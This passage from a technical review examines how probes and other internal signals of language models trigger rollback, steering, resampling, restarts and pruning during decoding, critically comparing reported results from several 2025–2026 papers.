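Banning the old wording can keep a model at temperature zero from repeating itself after it backs up. *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that describe images and sometimes mention objects that aren't there. Its classifier uses attention weights, which show how much the model draws on each part of its input. When the model names an object, the classifier estimates the risk that the object is absent from the image. If the risk is too high, the program cuts the cache back to just before the name, sets the probability of the name and its synonyms to zero, and lets the model continue at temperature zero. On one benchmark, this cut the rate of invented objects by 43.6%, while coverage of real objects stayed at 99.6% of its original level.

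The ban works because the classifier flags a particular word. In reasoning, an alarm usually covers a whole step and doesn't identify which token is wrong. If the program banned "72" in the baker's problem, the model could write 6 × 12 = 74 and still use the wrong number of ounces in a pound.

After an alarm, the model can resample the flagged step at a higher temperature. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) drew four new versions of the flagged step at temperatures from 0.7 to 1.15 and used the probe to choose among them. They also tested a backtracking rule that deletes the step before the flagged one and has the model write it again. That rule made correct traces wrong about as often as it fixed wrong ones, even though the test favoured rewriting, because the researchers had planted the errors and the model had no mistake of its own to repeat.

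Regenerating with less randomness sometimes works better. In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on balanced strings of 32 brackets (a shorter example is "[()]"). They then had it complete unusual strings from the first 25 to 31 symbols. A linear probe on the last layer's hidden state checked each new symbol. After an alarm, the program deleted the last four symbols, had the model write four new ones at temperature zero, and returned to ordinary sampling. It could do this up to four times per string.

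Over 10,000 prompts, errors fell from 240 to 179. But when the model rewrote the deleted symbols by ordinary sampling, it made 246 errors, so backtracking didn't help without the switch to temperature zero. Botta and colleagues suspect that unusual text leads the model into mistakes, and choosing the most likely symbols makes the text less unusual. The best change therefore depends on how the model was choosing symbols before the alarm. A model at temperature zero needs a new source of variation, while a model that was sampling may do better with less variation.

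Another option is to add a steering vector to the hidden states. But a vector that detects errors doesn't necessarily correct them. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe distinguished correct from incorrect traces well, but moving hidden states along its error direction didn't repair the answers. Blending in hidden states from a correct trace was worse, and in one setting it reduced a 3B model's accuracy to zero.

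### Latent Phase-Shift Rollback

Gupta and Kumar report a much better result with steering. Their method, Latent Phase-Shift Rollback, checks every token as Llama-3-8B writes it. It takes the hidden state h at layer 16 of 32 and compares its direction with the previous token's:

c_t = (h_t · h_{t−1}) / (|h_t| |h_{t−1}|)

Here c_t is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. An alarm requires c_t to be below −0.6, meaning the direction has turned by more than about 127 degrees.

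It also requires uncertainty about the next token. The program applies the model's output matrix to the layer-16 state, which gives an early version of the next-token probabilities p_j, and computes their entropy:

H_t = −Σ p_j log p_j

The entropy threshold is 2.5, about the uncertainty of an even choice among 12 tokens. Requiring entropy above this level filters out reversals at predictable tokens such as punctuation. Of the low-entropy reversals, 78% occurred during correct reasoning, and dropping the requirement lowered accuracy on the main test by 5 points. The trigger is a hand-built rule rather than a trained probe, and Gupta and Kumar tuned its thresholds on 100 separate problems.

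After an alarm, the program removes the latest token from the cache, adds a vector of length 0.1 to the layer-16 state, and generates the token again. The change can also affect later tokens, because they attend to cached keys and values that the layers above 16 computed from the altered state.

To build the vectors, Gupta and Kumar ran the model on 1,000 training problems. For each wrong attempt, they took the hidden state at the first reversal and subtracted it from the corresponding state in a correct solution. They then clustered the differences and kept 142 vectors.

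The program picks the vector with the largest dot product with the current hidden state, which is questionable. In their derivation, Gupta and Kumar start by looking for the vector that best matches the difference between the correct state and the current one. They then replace this difference with the current state, arguing that the correct and current states are close. But if the states are close, their difference is small and could point in any direction, so the rule may pick a vector unrelated to the error.

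In one of their examples, the model is finding the distance from a point to a line and writes √(9 + 16) = 4. After a rollback, it replaces that single token with 5 and reaches the right answer, 7/5. This works only if the alarm comes at the wrong digit itself.

The reported accuracies are:

| Method | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding at temperature zero | 28.8% | 79.8% | 8.3% |
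| Constant steering, no detector or rollback | 29.0% | 80.5% | 1.7% |
| Majority vote over 16 attempts | 36.2% | 88.1% | 8.3% |
| Latent Phase-Shift Rollback | 44.0% | 81.6% | 8.3% |

The gain is large on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It is small on GSM8K, where voting does much better. There is no gain on AIME, with 5 of 60 problems solved either way.

The trigger separated right from wrong answers best at layer 14, where its AUROC was 0.718, compared with 0.652 at layer 16. But running the whole method at layer 14 gave only 29.2% on MATH-500. Gupta and Kumar conclude that the best layer for detecting errors isn't the best one for correcting them. That may be true, but they built the steering vectors from layer 16, so the vectors may not fit layer 14. Detecting at layer 14 and steering at layer 16 would be a better test.

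### Can the detector account for the gain?

Gupta and Kumar's figure of 78% correct alarms comes from a separate test on 200 problems. The model got 150 of them (75%) wrong. The detector flagged 40 of the wrong answers and 11 of the right ones. Picking 51 answers at random would have caught about 38 wrong ones, only two fewer than the detector.

On the full MATH-500 set, the method corrected 80 of the 356 problems the model had originally got wrong, and caused it to get 4 of the other 144 wrong. If the detector caught 26.7% of the wrong answers, as in the separate test, it flagged about 95 of them. Changing a token or two would then have corrected 80 of those 95, or 84%. That rate is hard to believe, because the intervention is weak and its timing is little better than random.

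Other figures from the full run don't match the separate test of the detector. The program rolled back at least once on 62% of the problems in the full run, but flagged only 25.5% in the test. Of the problems without a rollback, 63% were answered correctly, compared with 26% of the unflagged problems in the test.

Without a rollback, the method should write the same text as ordinary decoding, so the full run implies that the trigger would have fired on about 80% of the wrong answers and 17% of the right ones. A detector that accurate would be useful, and correcting 80 of the roughly 286 wrong answers it flagged would be more plausible. The paper doesn't reconcile the two sets of figures, so it is unclear whether the detector is good or close to chance.

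The method also used far more tokens than its rollbacks can explain. It used 752 tokens per problem, while 16 ordinary attempts used 4,070, or about 254 each. The average problem had 1.6 rollbacks, and each requires one extra pass through the model, so rollbacks account for about two of the roughly 500 extra tokens.

The final solutions must have been about three times as long. Steering may have led the model to write longer and more careful solutions, or the runs may have differed in their prompts or length limits. If ordinary solutions were cut off before the answer more often, part of the gain would not come from error correction.

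Gupta and Kumar compare their method with constant steering, but not with random rollbacks. A control that rolled back equally often at random moments, with the same vectors and length limit, could do much to show whether the gain comes from detecting errors, from occasional steering at any moment, or from longer solutions.

### Flexible steering with backtracking

In *Steering When Necessary*, Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025) combine rollback and steering with a trained probe. Their main task is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They used answers labelled true or false to train a linear classifier on each of Llama-2-7B-chat's attention heads, the parts of a layer that gather information from earlier tokens. They kept the 24 heads whose classifiers were most accurate.

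As the model writes, the program averages the 24 classifiers' estimates that the answer is going wrong. If this average p exceeds a threshold β, the program deletes the last 10 tokens and starts steering. The steering strength is

r = p · α

where α is a constant. With α at 60, an error score of 0.5 gives a strength of 30 and a score of 0.8 gives 48. At each selected head, the program adds r times the classifier's own weight vector, which points towards true answers. Steering then stays on until the answer ends, and the program stops checking, so each answer gets at most one retry.

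Two language models judged whether the answers were truthful and informative. The main score, which multiplies the two percentages, rose from 66.5 to 80.6. Truthful answers rose from 66.8% to 93.9%, but informative ones fell from 99.5% to 85.8%, so the model also avoided the question more often.

Variants of the method show which parts matter:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 66.5 |
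| Steering after an alarm, without deleting anything | 62.1 |
| Deciding from the question alone | 72.6 |
| Steering every answer at a fixed strength | 76.1 |
| Threshold of zero, so that every answer triggers a retry | 78.2 |
| Full method | 80.6 |
| Fixed strength after an alarm | 82.1 |

Deleting text after an alarm makes a large difference. When the program steered but kept the existing text, the score was lower than with no intervention. Adjusting the steering strength to the error score doesn't help here, although it raised accuracy from 43.0% to 48.7% on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA.

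Choosing when to intervene adds only 2.4 points over retrying every answer. This may be because the probe raised an alarm on most answers. Cheng and colleagues count 407 alarms at a threshold of 0.4. They split TruthfulQA's 817 questions in two for cross-validation, so if the count covers one half, as seems likely, nearly every answer triggered a retry.

Of these alarms, 304 came within the first 10 tokens. The program starts checking at the tenth token, so each of these retries deleted the whole answer. In practice, the method mostly restarts answers with steering switched on.

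Cheng and colleagues also tested six other multiple-choice tasks, where average accuracy rose from 65.1% to 78.8%. Nearly all the gain came from three of them. Accuracy at choosing a short story's ending, for instance, rose from 60.2% to 93.5%, while accuracy on a broad test of knowledge rose only from 60.2% to 62.4%. None of these tasks requires a long derivation, so we can learn little from them about repairing one.

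### How far to go back

The best distance depends on where the mistake is. Suppose it lies d steps back, counting the latest step as 1. If the program deletes fewer than d steps, the mistake stays. If it deletes k steps and k is at least d, the model has to rewrite all k of them correctly. The chance of that is roughly

q · p^(k−1)

where q is the chance of getting the faulty step right this time and p is the chance for each of the other steps. With p at 98%, deleting three steps too many lowers the chance of success by about 6%. Deleting one too few leaves no chance unless the model notices the mistake later. A program that doesn't know d should therefore go back too far rather than not far enough, at least when the model is reliable on most steps.

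The value of d is usually unknown because probes have so far failed to locate the unrecoverable step, as *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* found. Most methods therefore back up a fixed distance. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025), a theoretical study of backtracking, calls deciding when and how often to go back a key obstacle, which earlier work had handled with ad hoc settings.

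The formula treats q as constant, but deleting more text may raise it by removing what led to the mistake. In their bracket experiment, Botta and colleagues restarted generation just before the model's error, where the text was still valid. This gave a correct string 33% of the time. Deleting one more symbol first raised this to 37%, two to 44%, four to 59% and eight to 79%.

That result probably overstates the benefit for reasoning. The prompts were at least 25 symbols long and the full strings 32, so the model had written at most seven symbols before its error, and deleting eight must have removed part of the prompt too. The prompts were unusual by design, and replacing part of one makes the task easier, but a program solving a maths problem can't change the question.

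Botta and colleagues also asked CodeLlama-7B to write test cases for a short Python function and measured the share of the requested cases that were correct and distinct. A linear probe on layer 27 triggered up to four retries, each deleting four tokens. The share was 66.0% without retries, 66.3% with random triggers, 71.4% with the probe and 71.9% with a perfect checker. The standard errors are as large as 4 points, so the probe's advantage is only suggestive. Random rollbacks, a control that Gupta and Kumar's experiment lacks, made almost no difference.

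In the full results, under a sampling setting that allows more unlikely tokens, the share was 63.9% with four-token cuts and 62.2% with ten-token cuts, a difference well within the noise. One comparison in the paper suggests that deleting ten tokens is harmful, but it compares the 62.2% with a result from a different sampling setting.

Cheng and colleagues found that longer cuts generally helped. They tried cutting 2, 5, 10 and 20 tokens. Restarting the answer after any alarm raised the score from 80.6 to 81.6, and letting the model finish before checking and restarting gave 82.0. Longer cuts help this method partly because steering then covers more of the answer.

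Gupta and Kumar found the opposite. On 100 validation problems, accuracy was 44.3% when the program went back one token, 41.8% for two and 39.1% for three. Their vectors come from hidden states at the moment of reversal, so they may fit earlier tokens less well. The figures are also doubtful, because a single run on 100 problems can only give whole percentages, and the 28.8% listed for no rollback is identical to the result on the full 500-problem test. Even if the figures are correct, the differences amount to a few problems.

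All these distances are short compared with a reasoning step, which can be hundreds of tokens long. The bracket strings and short answers also differ from derivations in which an early mistake affects everything that follows. None of the experiments shows how far back to go in a long solution.

Sometimes even the best backup distance doesn't help much. *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (2026) studies models that fill in masked positions in a text instead of writing from left to right. On puzzles, a probe identified wrong cells with an AUROC of 0.838, compared with 0.685 for the model's own confidence. Masking a wrong cell and predicting it again rarely fixed it, because the surrounding text still led the model to the same answer. Reopening everything written after the first error helped somewhat. The best fixed distance repaired 13 cases, and using the correct answer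 to choose the best distance for each puzzle repaired only 15.

*Look Before You Leap* (2026) objects more generally that a model which checks and corrects its own text from the same internal representations is poorly equipped to escape a wrong conviction, and that rollback comes too late to prevent one. It proposes using internal signals to steer the model before it makes a false statement. Yang and colleagues' results show that going back can work when the program explicitly rules out the wrong answer. The objection is stronger when the model can choose the same answer again.

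### Letting tests decide when to go back

Running model-written code can reveal a mistake without a probe. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?*, used this idea in a rollback system that they tested on seven code models. After the model writes each step of roughly one line, the system adds whatever the unfinished program needs to run, then checks its syntax, runs the public tests and looks for repetition.

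If a check fails, the system goes back to the reported error. If the report gives no usable location, or the same location fails more than twice in a row, the system goes back to the statement where the model was most uncertain. The main version measures uncertainty by the highest token entropy in each statement. Before the model tries again, the system multiplies the weight of the failed continuation by 0.9, which makes it slightly less likely.

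These uncertainty scores come from token probabilities, not from a probe on hidden states. The system is still relevant to probes because it separates the decision to go back from the choice of where to go. With CodeLlama-7B at a temperature of 0.2 and a budget of 1,536 tokens per problem, Wu and colleagues compared three strategies on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python tasks:

| Strategy | Solved | Average rollbacks | Average tokens |
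|---|---|---|---|
| Restart from the beginning | 23.2% | none | 1,224 |
| Go back to the reported error | 32.3% | 72.2 | 935 |
| Use uncertainty when the reported location fails | 41.5% | 13.4 | 644 |

The number of rollbacks helps explain the difference. Going back only to the reported line often leaves the real mistake in place, and the model gets stuck. Moving to another uncertain statement lets it get unstuck. On a set of 90 harder competition problems, the first two strategies each solved two and the third solved four, which is too few to tell the strategies apart.

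A second experiment suggests that uncertainty is a poor substitute for the tests. CodeLlama-7B solved 23% of the HumanEval tasks without rollback and 33% when test feedback guided the rollbacks. It solved 39%, or about 10 more tasks, when uncertainty also helped choose the location. It solved 27% when uncertainty alone guided the rollbacks. Wu and colleagues ran each setting once and give no confidence intervals.

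Their broader comparison with restarts is less informative than it looks, because it used a temperature of zero, at which a restart from the same prompt should produce the same program every time. Across the seven models, the full system solved 13 to 20 percentage points more HumanEval tasks than restarting with the same token budget. Consistent with this problem, CodeLlama-7B solved 23% of the tasks both with restarts and with a single ordinary attempt. The comparison at a temperature of 0.2 is fairer because each restart can produce something new.

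By the same reasoning, rolling back at temperature zero without lowering the weight of the failed continuation should reproduce the old text. Yet the system solved 37% of the tasks without this penalty, only two percentage points fewer than the full version. Something else must have changed the text between attempts, but the paper doesn't explain what.

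## How do internal signals decide when to draw more samples?

Backtracking requires knowing roughly where the reasoning went wrong, and probes are poor at locating the error. Sampling requires only a score for each attempt, which the program can use to choose among several attempts or to decide whether one is good enough.

Programs use the score in three main ways. They can draw several versions of every step and keep the one with the best score, finish one attempt and draw more only if its score is low, or monitor the score during an attempt and restart from the question if it looks bad.

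These designs need different information. A probe that has only learned to recognise hard questions can't choose among versions of a step, because they all belong to the same question. It could still be good at deciding which questions should get extra attempts. For a restart, the score has to show that the current attempt is worse than a fresh one is likely to be.

### Choosing among versions of a step

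ReProbe, the small transformer from the opening section, scores candidate steps as the model writes them. It appeared in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Multi-Step Reasoning by Probing Internal States* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, ACL conference, July 2026). An earlier version, *Reasoning with Confidence* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025), calls the probe an uncertainty head and compares it in detail with process reward models.

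In that version, the probe takes two inputs for each token in a step, the attention weights on the one to three preceding tokens and the model's scores for the most likely next tokens, rather than the hidden states themselves. A linear layer compresses these numbers, a few transformer layers combine information across the step's tokens, and a small classifier turns the average of the resulting token representations into an error score.

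Ni and colleagues trained one probe on step labels from DeepSeek-R1 and another on labels from Qwen3-8B, the model under study. The strongest reward model they compared with the probes was trained on 27 times as much data as the probes were.

They measured error detection by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, recall is the detection rate, and the area averages precision over all levels of recall. Random guessing scores about the share of steps that are wrong, not 0.5. These are averages over three maths benchmarks, three planning benchmarks (such as scheduling meetings) and two sets of general questions:

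| Scorer | Maths | Planning | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| Token probabilities | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Probe, DeepSeek-R1 labels | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Probe, Qwen3-8B's own labels | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.40 |

The best reward model is clearly better than the probe on maths, which it was built for. The probe is slightly better on planning, although both were trained only on maths. DeepSeek-R1 labelled the test steps as well as one probe's training data, which could favour that probe, but the self-labelled probe did about as well. Probes and reward models seem to detect partly different errors. A simple combination of the probe and a reward model scored 0.61 on the MATH benchmark, while that reward model alone scored 0.59 and the probe alone scored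 0.53.

Better error detection didn't always lead to better answers. Ni and colleagues used the scores in two ways. In best-of-N selection, Qwen3-8B wrote ten complete solutions (five for planning), and the program kept the one whose worst step scored best. In step search, it wrote five versions of each step, kept the best one and continued from there. The table gives accuracy in per cent, using the probe with DeepSeek-R1 labels:

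| Method | Maths | Planning | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 87.4 | 12.4 | 89.8 |
| Best of N, token probabilities | 88.2 | 19.0 | 90.1 |
| Best of N, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 89.2 | 13.1 | 92.5 |
| Best of N, probe | 89.0 | 16.7 | 92.8 |
| Best of N, perfect choice | 98.8 | 37.6 | 98.8 |
| Step search, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 74.2 | 12.5 | 60.7 |
| Step search, probe | 73.3 | 16.8 | 64.4 |

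For whole solutions, the probe roughly matched a reward model hundreds of times its size. But token probabilities, which need no training, did better on planning and came within 0.1 points of the probe across all eight benchmarks. All the scorers fell far short of choosing perfectly.

Step search did much worse than a single attempt on maths and general questions, whichever scorer guided it. This is probably because Ni and colleagues raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 to make the five versions differ. The model writes more bad steps at that setting, and small losses per step compound over a solution. The experiment shows that the probe can replace a reward model in step search, but gives no reason to use step search on problems the model already solves well.

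Chen, Hu and Hong (2026), in *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also select step by step, but they combine the probe's score with the model's own token probabilities. They trained a linear probe on each attention head, using examples of right and wrong next steps, and found that the best heads told them apart with up to 85% accuracy. They then joined the outputs of the best heads into one vector and trained a linear classifier on it. A candidate step C receives the score

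Score(C) = λ · β(C) + (1 − λ) · P(C)

where β(C) is the classifier's confidence in the step, P(C) is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and λ is 0.5. Suppose the baker's model writes two versions of step 2. The version with 72 ounces has a token probability of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.3, for a score of 0.60. The version with 96 ounces has 0.7 and 0.8, for a score of 0.75, so the program keeps the right version even though the model found it less likely. (These figures are invented.)

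Across five benchmarks, the method averaged 53.3%, 58.7% and 71.5% with the three sizes of Llama 2. Majority voting averaged 52.7%, 57.2% and 70.6%, and search guided by a process reward model did slightly worse than voting. With a 7B reasoning model, the method averaged 77.6% and the reward-guided search 77.5%. On grade-school maths, that reasoning model scored 84.0% with the method and 85.3% with a single ordinary attempt.

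When Chen, Hu and Hong picked among the candidates at random instead of by score, accuracy fell, often below that of one ordinary attempt. So the scores matter, but partly because they make up for the lower quality of the candidates. The researchers also asked the 7B Llama model to revise a step whenever the best candidate's confidence was below 0.5, which raised average accuracy from 53.3% to 53.7%.

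### Sampling more after a low score

Step selection uses extra compute on every step of every problem. It takes less compute to have the model generate one complete answer at temperature zero, which is often its most accurate setting, and draw more samples only if that answer looks doubtful.

*Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies* (Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues, 2025) presents LiLaVe, a probe that takes as input the hidden states of an answer's last 16 tokens at five layers, 80 vectors in all. A set of decision trees uses each vector to estimate the probability that the final answer is correct, and LiLaVe's score is the average of these estimates. The training data for each benchmark were 5,000 solutions by Llama 3.1 8B to 1,000 questions, each labeled by whether its final answer was correct.

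LiLaVe's AUROC ranged from 0.78 to 0.93 on five maths benchmarks, compared with 0.60 to 0.79 for the model's own confidence ratings and 0.63 to 0.81 for token probabilities. Two 8B reward models, each trained on more than 250,000 examples, did about as well as LiLaVe. Transfer between benchmarks was uneven. On linear equations, a probe trained on grade-school problems had an AUROC of 0.87, but one trained on competition problems had 0.53, close to guessing.

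These AUROCs pool answers to different questions, so they may partly reflect how hard each question is. That matters less when the program is only choosing which questions get more samples.

In conditional majority voting, the program accepts the first answer if its score is above a threshold. Otherwise it draws n more answers at temperature 1 and takes a vote. If a share f of questions falls below the threshold, the average number of samples per question is

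1 + f · n

If 30% of questions fall below the threshold and each of those gets 16 extra samples, the program draws an average of 5.8 samples per question, about a third as many as voting over 16 samples every time. For the same total number of samples, the program can use a larger vote on the doubtful questions.

Piotrowski and colleagues varied the threshold and n, from 1 to 256, and plotted accuracy against the total number of samples. Conditional voting was more accurate than ordinary voting over a wide range of budgets, mainly the smaller ones. They don't report a single figure for the samples saved. The curves plot results for many settings on the test questions, so the best points are somewhat optimistic. A user would have to choose the threshold and n on other questions and might do a little worse.

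Using a fixed number of samples, n, is another limitation. In early tests, later answers tended to disagree with each other more when the first answer had a lower score. A program could therefore draw a few samples after a mildly low score and many after a very low one.

Conditional self-correction uses the same threshold but asks the model to rewrite its answer instead of voting. The threshold matters because accuracy fell by 15 to 30 percentage points when Llama had to correct every answer. The prompt told the model that its solution contained mistakes and its answer was wrong, even when the answer was right.

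Correcting only low-scoring answers produced clear gains on linear equations and on a harder variant of the grade-school problems, and smaller gains elsewhere. The best threshold differed between benchmarks. The small gains are weak evidence that correction helps, because one possible threshold is so low that the model never corrects anything, so the best result on each curve can't be worse than leaving the answers alone.

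LiLaVe can also pick one answer from a set, but this did worse than majority voting when there were many samples.

### Stopping an attempt while it runs

Waiting for the final answer wastes compute if an attempt has been hopeless for thousands of tokens. *Beyond the Trace* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) scores the attempt every 256 tokens and restarts from the question if evidence against the attempt builds up.

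Their scores start from a readout called J64. It uses a Jacobian lens, a fitted linear map that links a hidden state to words the model might later write. The lens gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The researchers took the directions that stood out in a sample of reasoning and merged similar ones into 64 axes, which they then named after concepts such as caution, arithmetic and constraint. For a hidden state h, the readout is

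J64(h) = A⁺(h − μ)

where the columns of A are the 64 axes, μ is the average hidden state on a few neutral sentences, and A⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of A, which allows for axes that aren't at right angles. An axis can read high without its words appearing in the text. In 99.6% of cases, no related word occurred within eight tokens of a high reading.

The names make the readout easier to interpret but probably don't help with prediction. Sixty-four unnamed directions from principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise data, did at least as well at choosing among finished attempts.

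A second readout, R64, uses routing data instead of hidden states. The models in these experiments are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks, or experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. R64 records how much each expert contributes in three layers and how evenly the router spreads its choices, then uses a linear regression to estimate the 64 readings. Its median correlation with J64 was between 0.69 and 0.86, depending on the model and its settings. The researchers' software saves routing data during generation but not hidden states, so J64 required running each trace through the model again. A system that can read hidden states during generation doesn't need R64.

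Neither readout is an error score in itself. A classifier made of decision trees takes the average readings over each 256-token window and estimates the chance that the attempt will fail, either by giving a wrong answer or by reaching the length limit without one. The controller then adds up the evidence:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + s_t − κ)

Here s_t is the latest window's score and κ is the median window score in the training data. S starts at zero, rises after windows that look worse than usual, and falls after better ones, but never below zero. When S exceeds a threshold τ and the model has written at least 512 tokens, the program drops the attempt and starts over.

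Suppose κ is 0.40, τ is 0.50 and the scores are as follows (all invented):

| Tokens written | Window score s | Running total S |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 512 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 768 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1,024 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 1,280 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 1,536 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The program stops the attempt after 1,536 tokens. The last window is the third bad one in a row, though not the worst. A rule that tested each window separately would either react to a brief lapse or miss long stretches of moderate doubt, depending on its threshold. Without the floor at zero, the good first window would have left S at −0.30, and S would have reached only 0.30 after six windows, below the threshold.

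If a complete attempt averages 10,000 tokens, this false start adds about 0.15 of an attempt to the total token count. The controller allows two to six restarts, depending on the setting, and then lets the next attempt finish.

Chen and colleagues tested the controller by replaying stored attempts at 120 competition problems, with up to 64 attempts per problem. Their program went through the attempts in random order, cut each one where the controller would have stopped it, and counted the tokens up to that point. Since a restart is another independent attempt, this should give realistic estimates of accuracy, but it leaves out the delays of a live system.

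They also chose the settings more carefully than was done in the LiLaVe experiments. For each target number of attempts, they picked τ and the number of restarts on one set of questions and measured accuracy on another. When no setting matched the target exactly, they chose randomly between two. If the two settings used 1.3 and 1.5 attempts, they would reach a target of 1.4 by using each half the time.

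The table shows accuracy in per cent for four kinds of score. Compute is given as a multiple of one uninterrupted attempt, and the last column gives the range actually used across the four scores. Baseline accuracy without restarts was 56.8% for gpt-oss-20b at its high-effort setting and 78.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B in thinking mode.

| Model, target cost | J64 | R64 | Token confidence | Swapped scores | Actual cost |
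|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, 1.2 | 58.3 | 59.2 | 58.7 | 57.0 | 1.20 to 1.22 |
| gpt-oss-20b, 1.4 | 62.2 | 60.8 | 60.0 | 57.8 | 1.41 to 1.45 |
| gpt-oss-20b, 1.6 | 62.9 | 60.8 | 59.8 | 57.7 | 1.50 to 1.59 |
| gpt-oss-20b, 2.0 | 63.5 | 60.8 | 59.4 | 57.6 | 1.50 to 1.76 |
| Qwen3-30B, 1.4 | 79.6 | 79.5 | 79.2 | 78.6 | 1.36 to 1.43 |
| Qwen3-30B, 1.6 | 80.0 | 79.9 | 79.2 | 78.5 | 1.36 to 1.65 |
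| Qwen3-30B, 2.0 | 80.1 | 80.1 | 79.2 | 78.4 | 1.36 to 1.92 |

Token confidence is a score computed from next-token probabilities alone and fed to the same controller. It did as well as J64 at the lowest compute budget, but did worse than J64 on gpt-oss-20b as the budget grew. On Qwen, its compute use stayed at 1.36 whatever the target.

### Is the score about the attempt or the question?

The column of swapped scores shows the most informative control. For each question, the researchers gave one attempt the whole sequence of scores from another attempt at the same question, then ran the controller as before.

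The swap preserves almost everything else about the scores. They have the same range and vary from window to window in the same way. Hard questions still get high scores and easy ones low scores, because scores are swapped only between attempts at the same question. If the original scores reflected only difficulty, or if restarting helped no matter when it happened, the swapped scores would work just as well.

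Swapped scores raised accuracy by at most about one point over no restarts. J64 beat swapped scores by 1.3 to 5.9 points on gpt-oss-20b and by 1.1 to 1.7 points on Qwen, while the number of attempts used never differed by more than 0.13. J64's advantage must therefore come from information about the particular attempt.

The same control shows that a pooled AUROC can be misleading. For single windows, J64's failure scores had an AUROC of 0.720, and the swapped scores still had 0.679. By that measure, about four fifths of the apparent skill above chance came from information about the question, and only the remaining fifth is useful for restarts. Bulut similarly found that difficulty can account for most of a probe's AUROC.

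It is less clear what the scores detect about an attempt. On gpt-oss-20b, 41% of attempts hit the 32,768-token limit before finishing, and 96% of those that finished were right. About 95% of the failures were therefore attempts that hit the limit, so the controller may mostly detect reasoning that is going in circles. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the readout doesn't predict the outcome before the model has committed to an answer.

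Circling is worth detecting, but extracting answers from unfinished attempts is a simpler remedy for some of it. A third of those attempts already contained the correct answer. Extracting those answers would raise accuracy from 56.8% to 70.9% without any restarts, while the best controller reached 63.5%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because attempts that ran out of space under the controller might also contain usable answers. On Qwen, where extraction changed accuracy by less than a percentage point, the controller's gains were also much smaller.

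### Dropping the weakest of many attempts

The same kind of score can also reduce the number of samples. STEP, introduced in *Hidden States as Early Signals* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), starts 64 attempts at once and drops the least promising ones along the way. Because STEP compares attempts at the same question, the question's difficulty affects them all equally and can't determine which ones STEP drops.

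STEP's probe is a two-layer network that reads the last layer's hidden state at the end of each step. It was trained on 5,000 correct and 5,000 incorrect attempts at older competition problems, with every step labeled correct or incorrect according to the attempt's final answer. An attempt's score is the average of the probe's scores for its steps so far.

STEP drops an attempt when the graphics processor runs out of memory, not when a score falls below a threshold. Every running attempt has its own KV cache, and when the caches fill the memory, standard software pauses some attempts until others finish. In one of the researchers' tests, this waiting made up 40% of the total time. STEP instead deletes the lowest-scoring attempt and its cache so the others can continue. It then picks the final answer by a vote among the remaining attempts, weighted by their scores.

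The table compares STEP with majority voting over 64 complete attempts, using the AIME competition of 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions:

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, voting | Accuracy, STEP | Time, voting | Time, STEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AIME | 86.7% | 88.3% | 1,430 s | 675 s |
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA | 68.1% | 68.5% | 252 s | 223 s |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, AIME | 83.3% | 85.0% | 2,259 s | 891 s |
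| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, GPQA | 67.1% | 68.2% | 484 s | 378 s |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, AIME | 86.7% | 87.5% | 1,687 s | 519 s |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GPQA | 76.3% | 76.7% | 1,081 s | 445 s |

Liang and colleagues report an average time saving of 45% to 70%, but this figure holds for competition maths, where traces are long and memory fills quickly. With the two smaller models, the saving on science, code and logic questions was 8% to 22%.

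On long problems, STEP saved time mainly by reducing waiting. In a breakdown for one model and competition, it cut waiting by 1,526 seconds and writing by 232 seconds. Any rule that freed memory at the same moments would have saved most of this time. The probe contributes by choosing attempts that aren't needed for the vote, and a control that dropped attempts at random would show how much that choice matters.

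The gain in accuracy appears to come from the weighted vote, not from the pruning. When the researchers kept all 64 attempts and used the probe only to weight their votes, accuracy matched that of pruning or exceeded it by up to 2.5 points in all six comparisons. So pruning saves a lot of time but loses a little accuracy. On HMMT 2025, another maths competition, the 8B model reached 70.0% with plain voting, 73.3% with STEP and 75.8% with weighted votes from all the attempts. Weighting votes by the scores of a 7B process reward model helped less, reaching 71.7%.

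Chen and colleagues also found that weighting votes by R64 score beat plain majority voting in seven of eight combinations of model and setting, although the average gains were only 0.3 to 2.3 points. On 223 questions where plain voting failed, choosing an attempt by its J64 score gave a correct answer 17.0% of the time, compared with 8.7% for a random pick.

### Accepting only part of a draft

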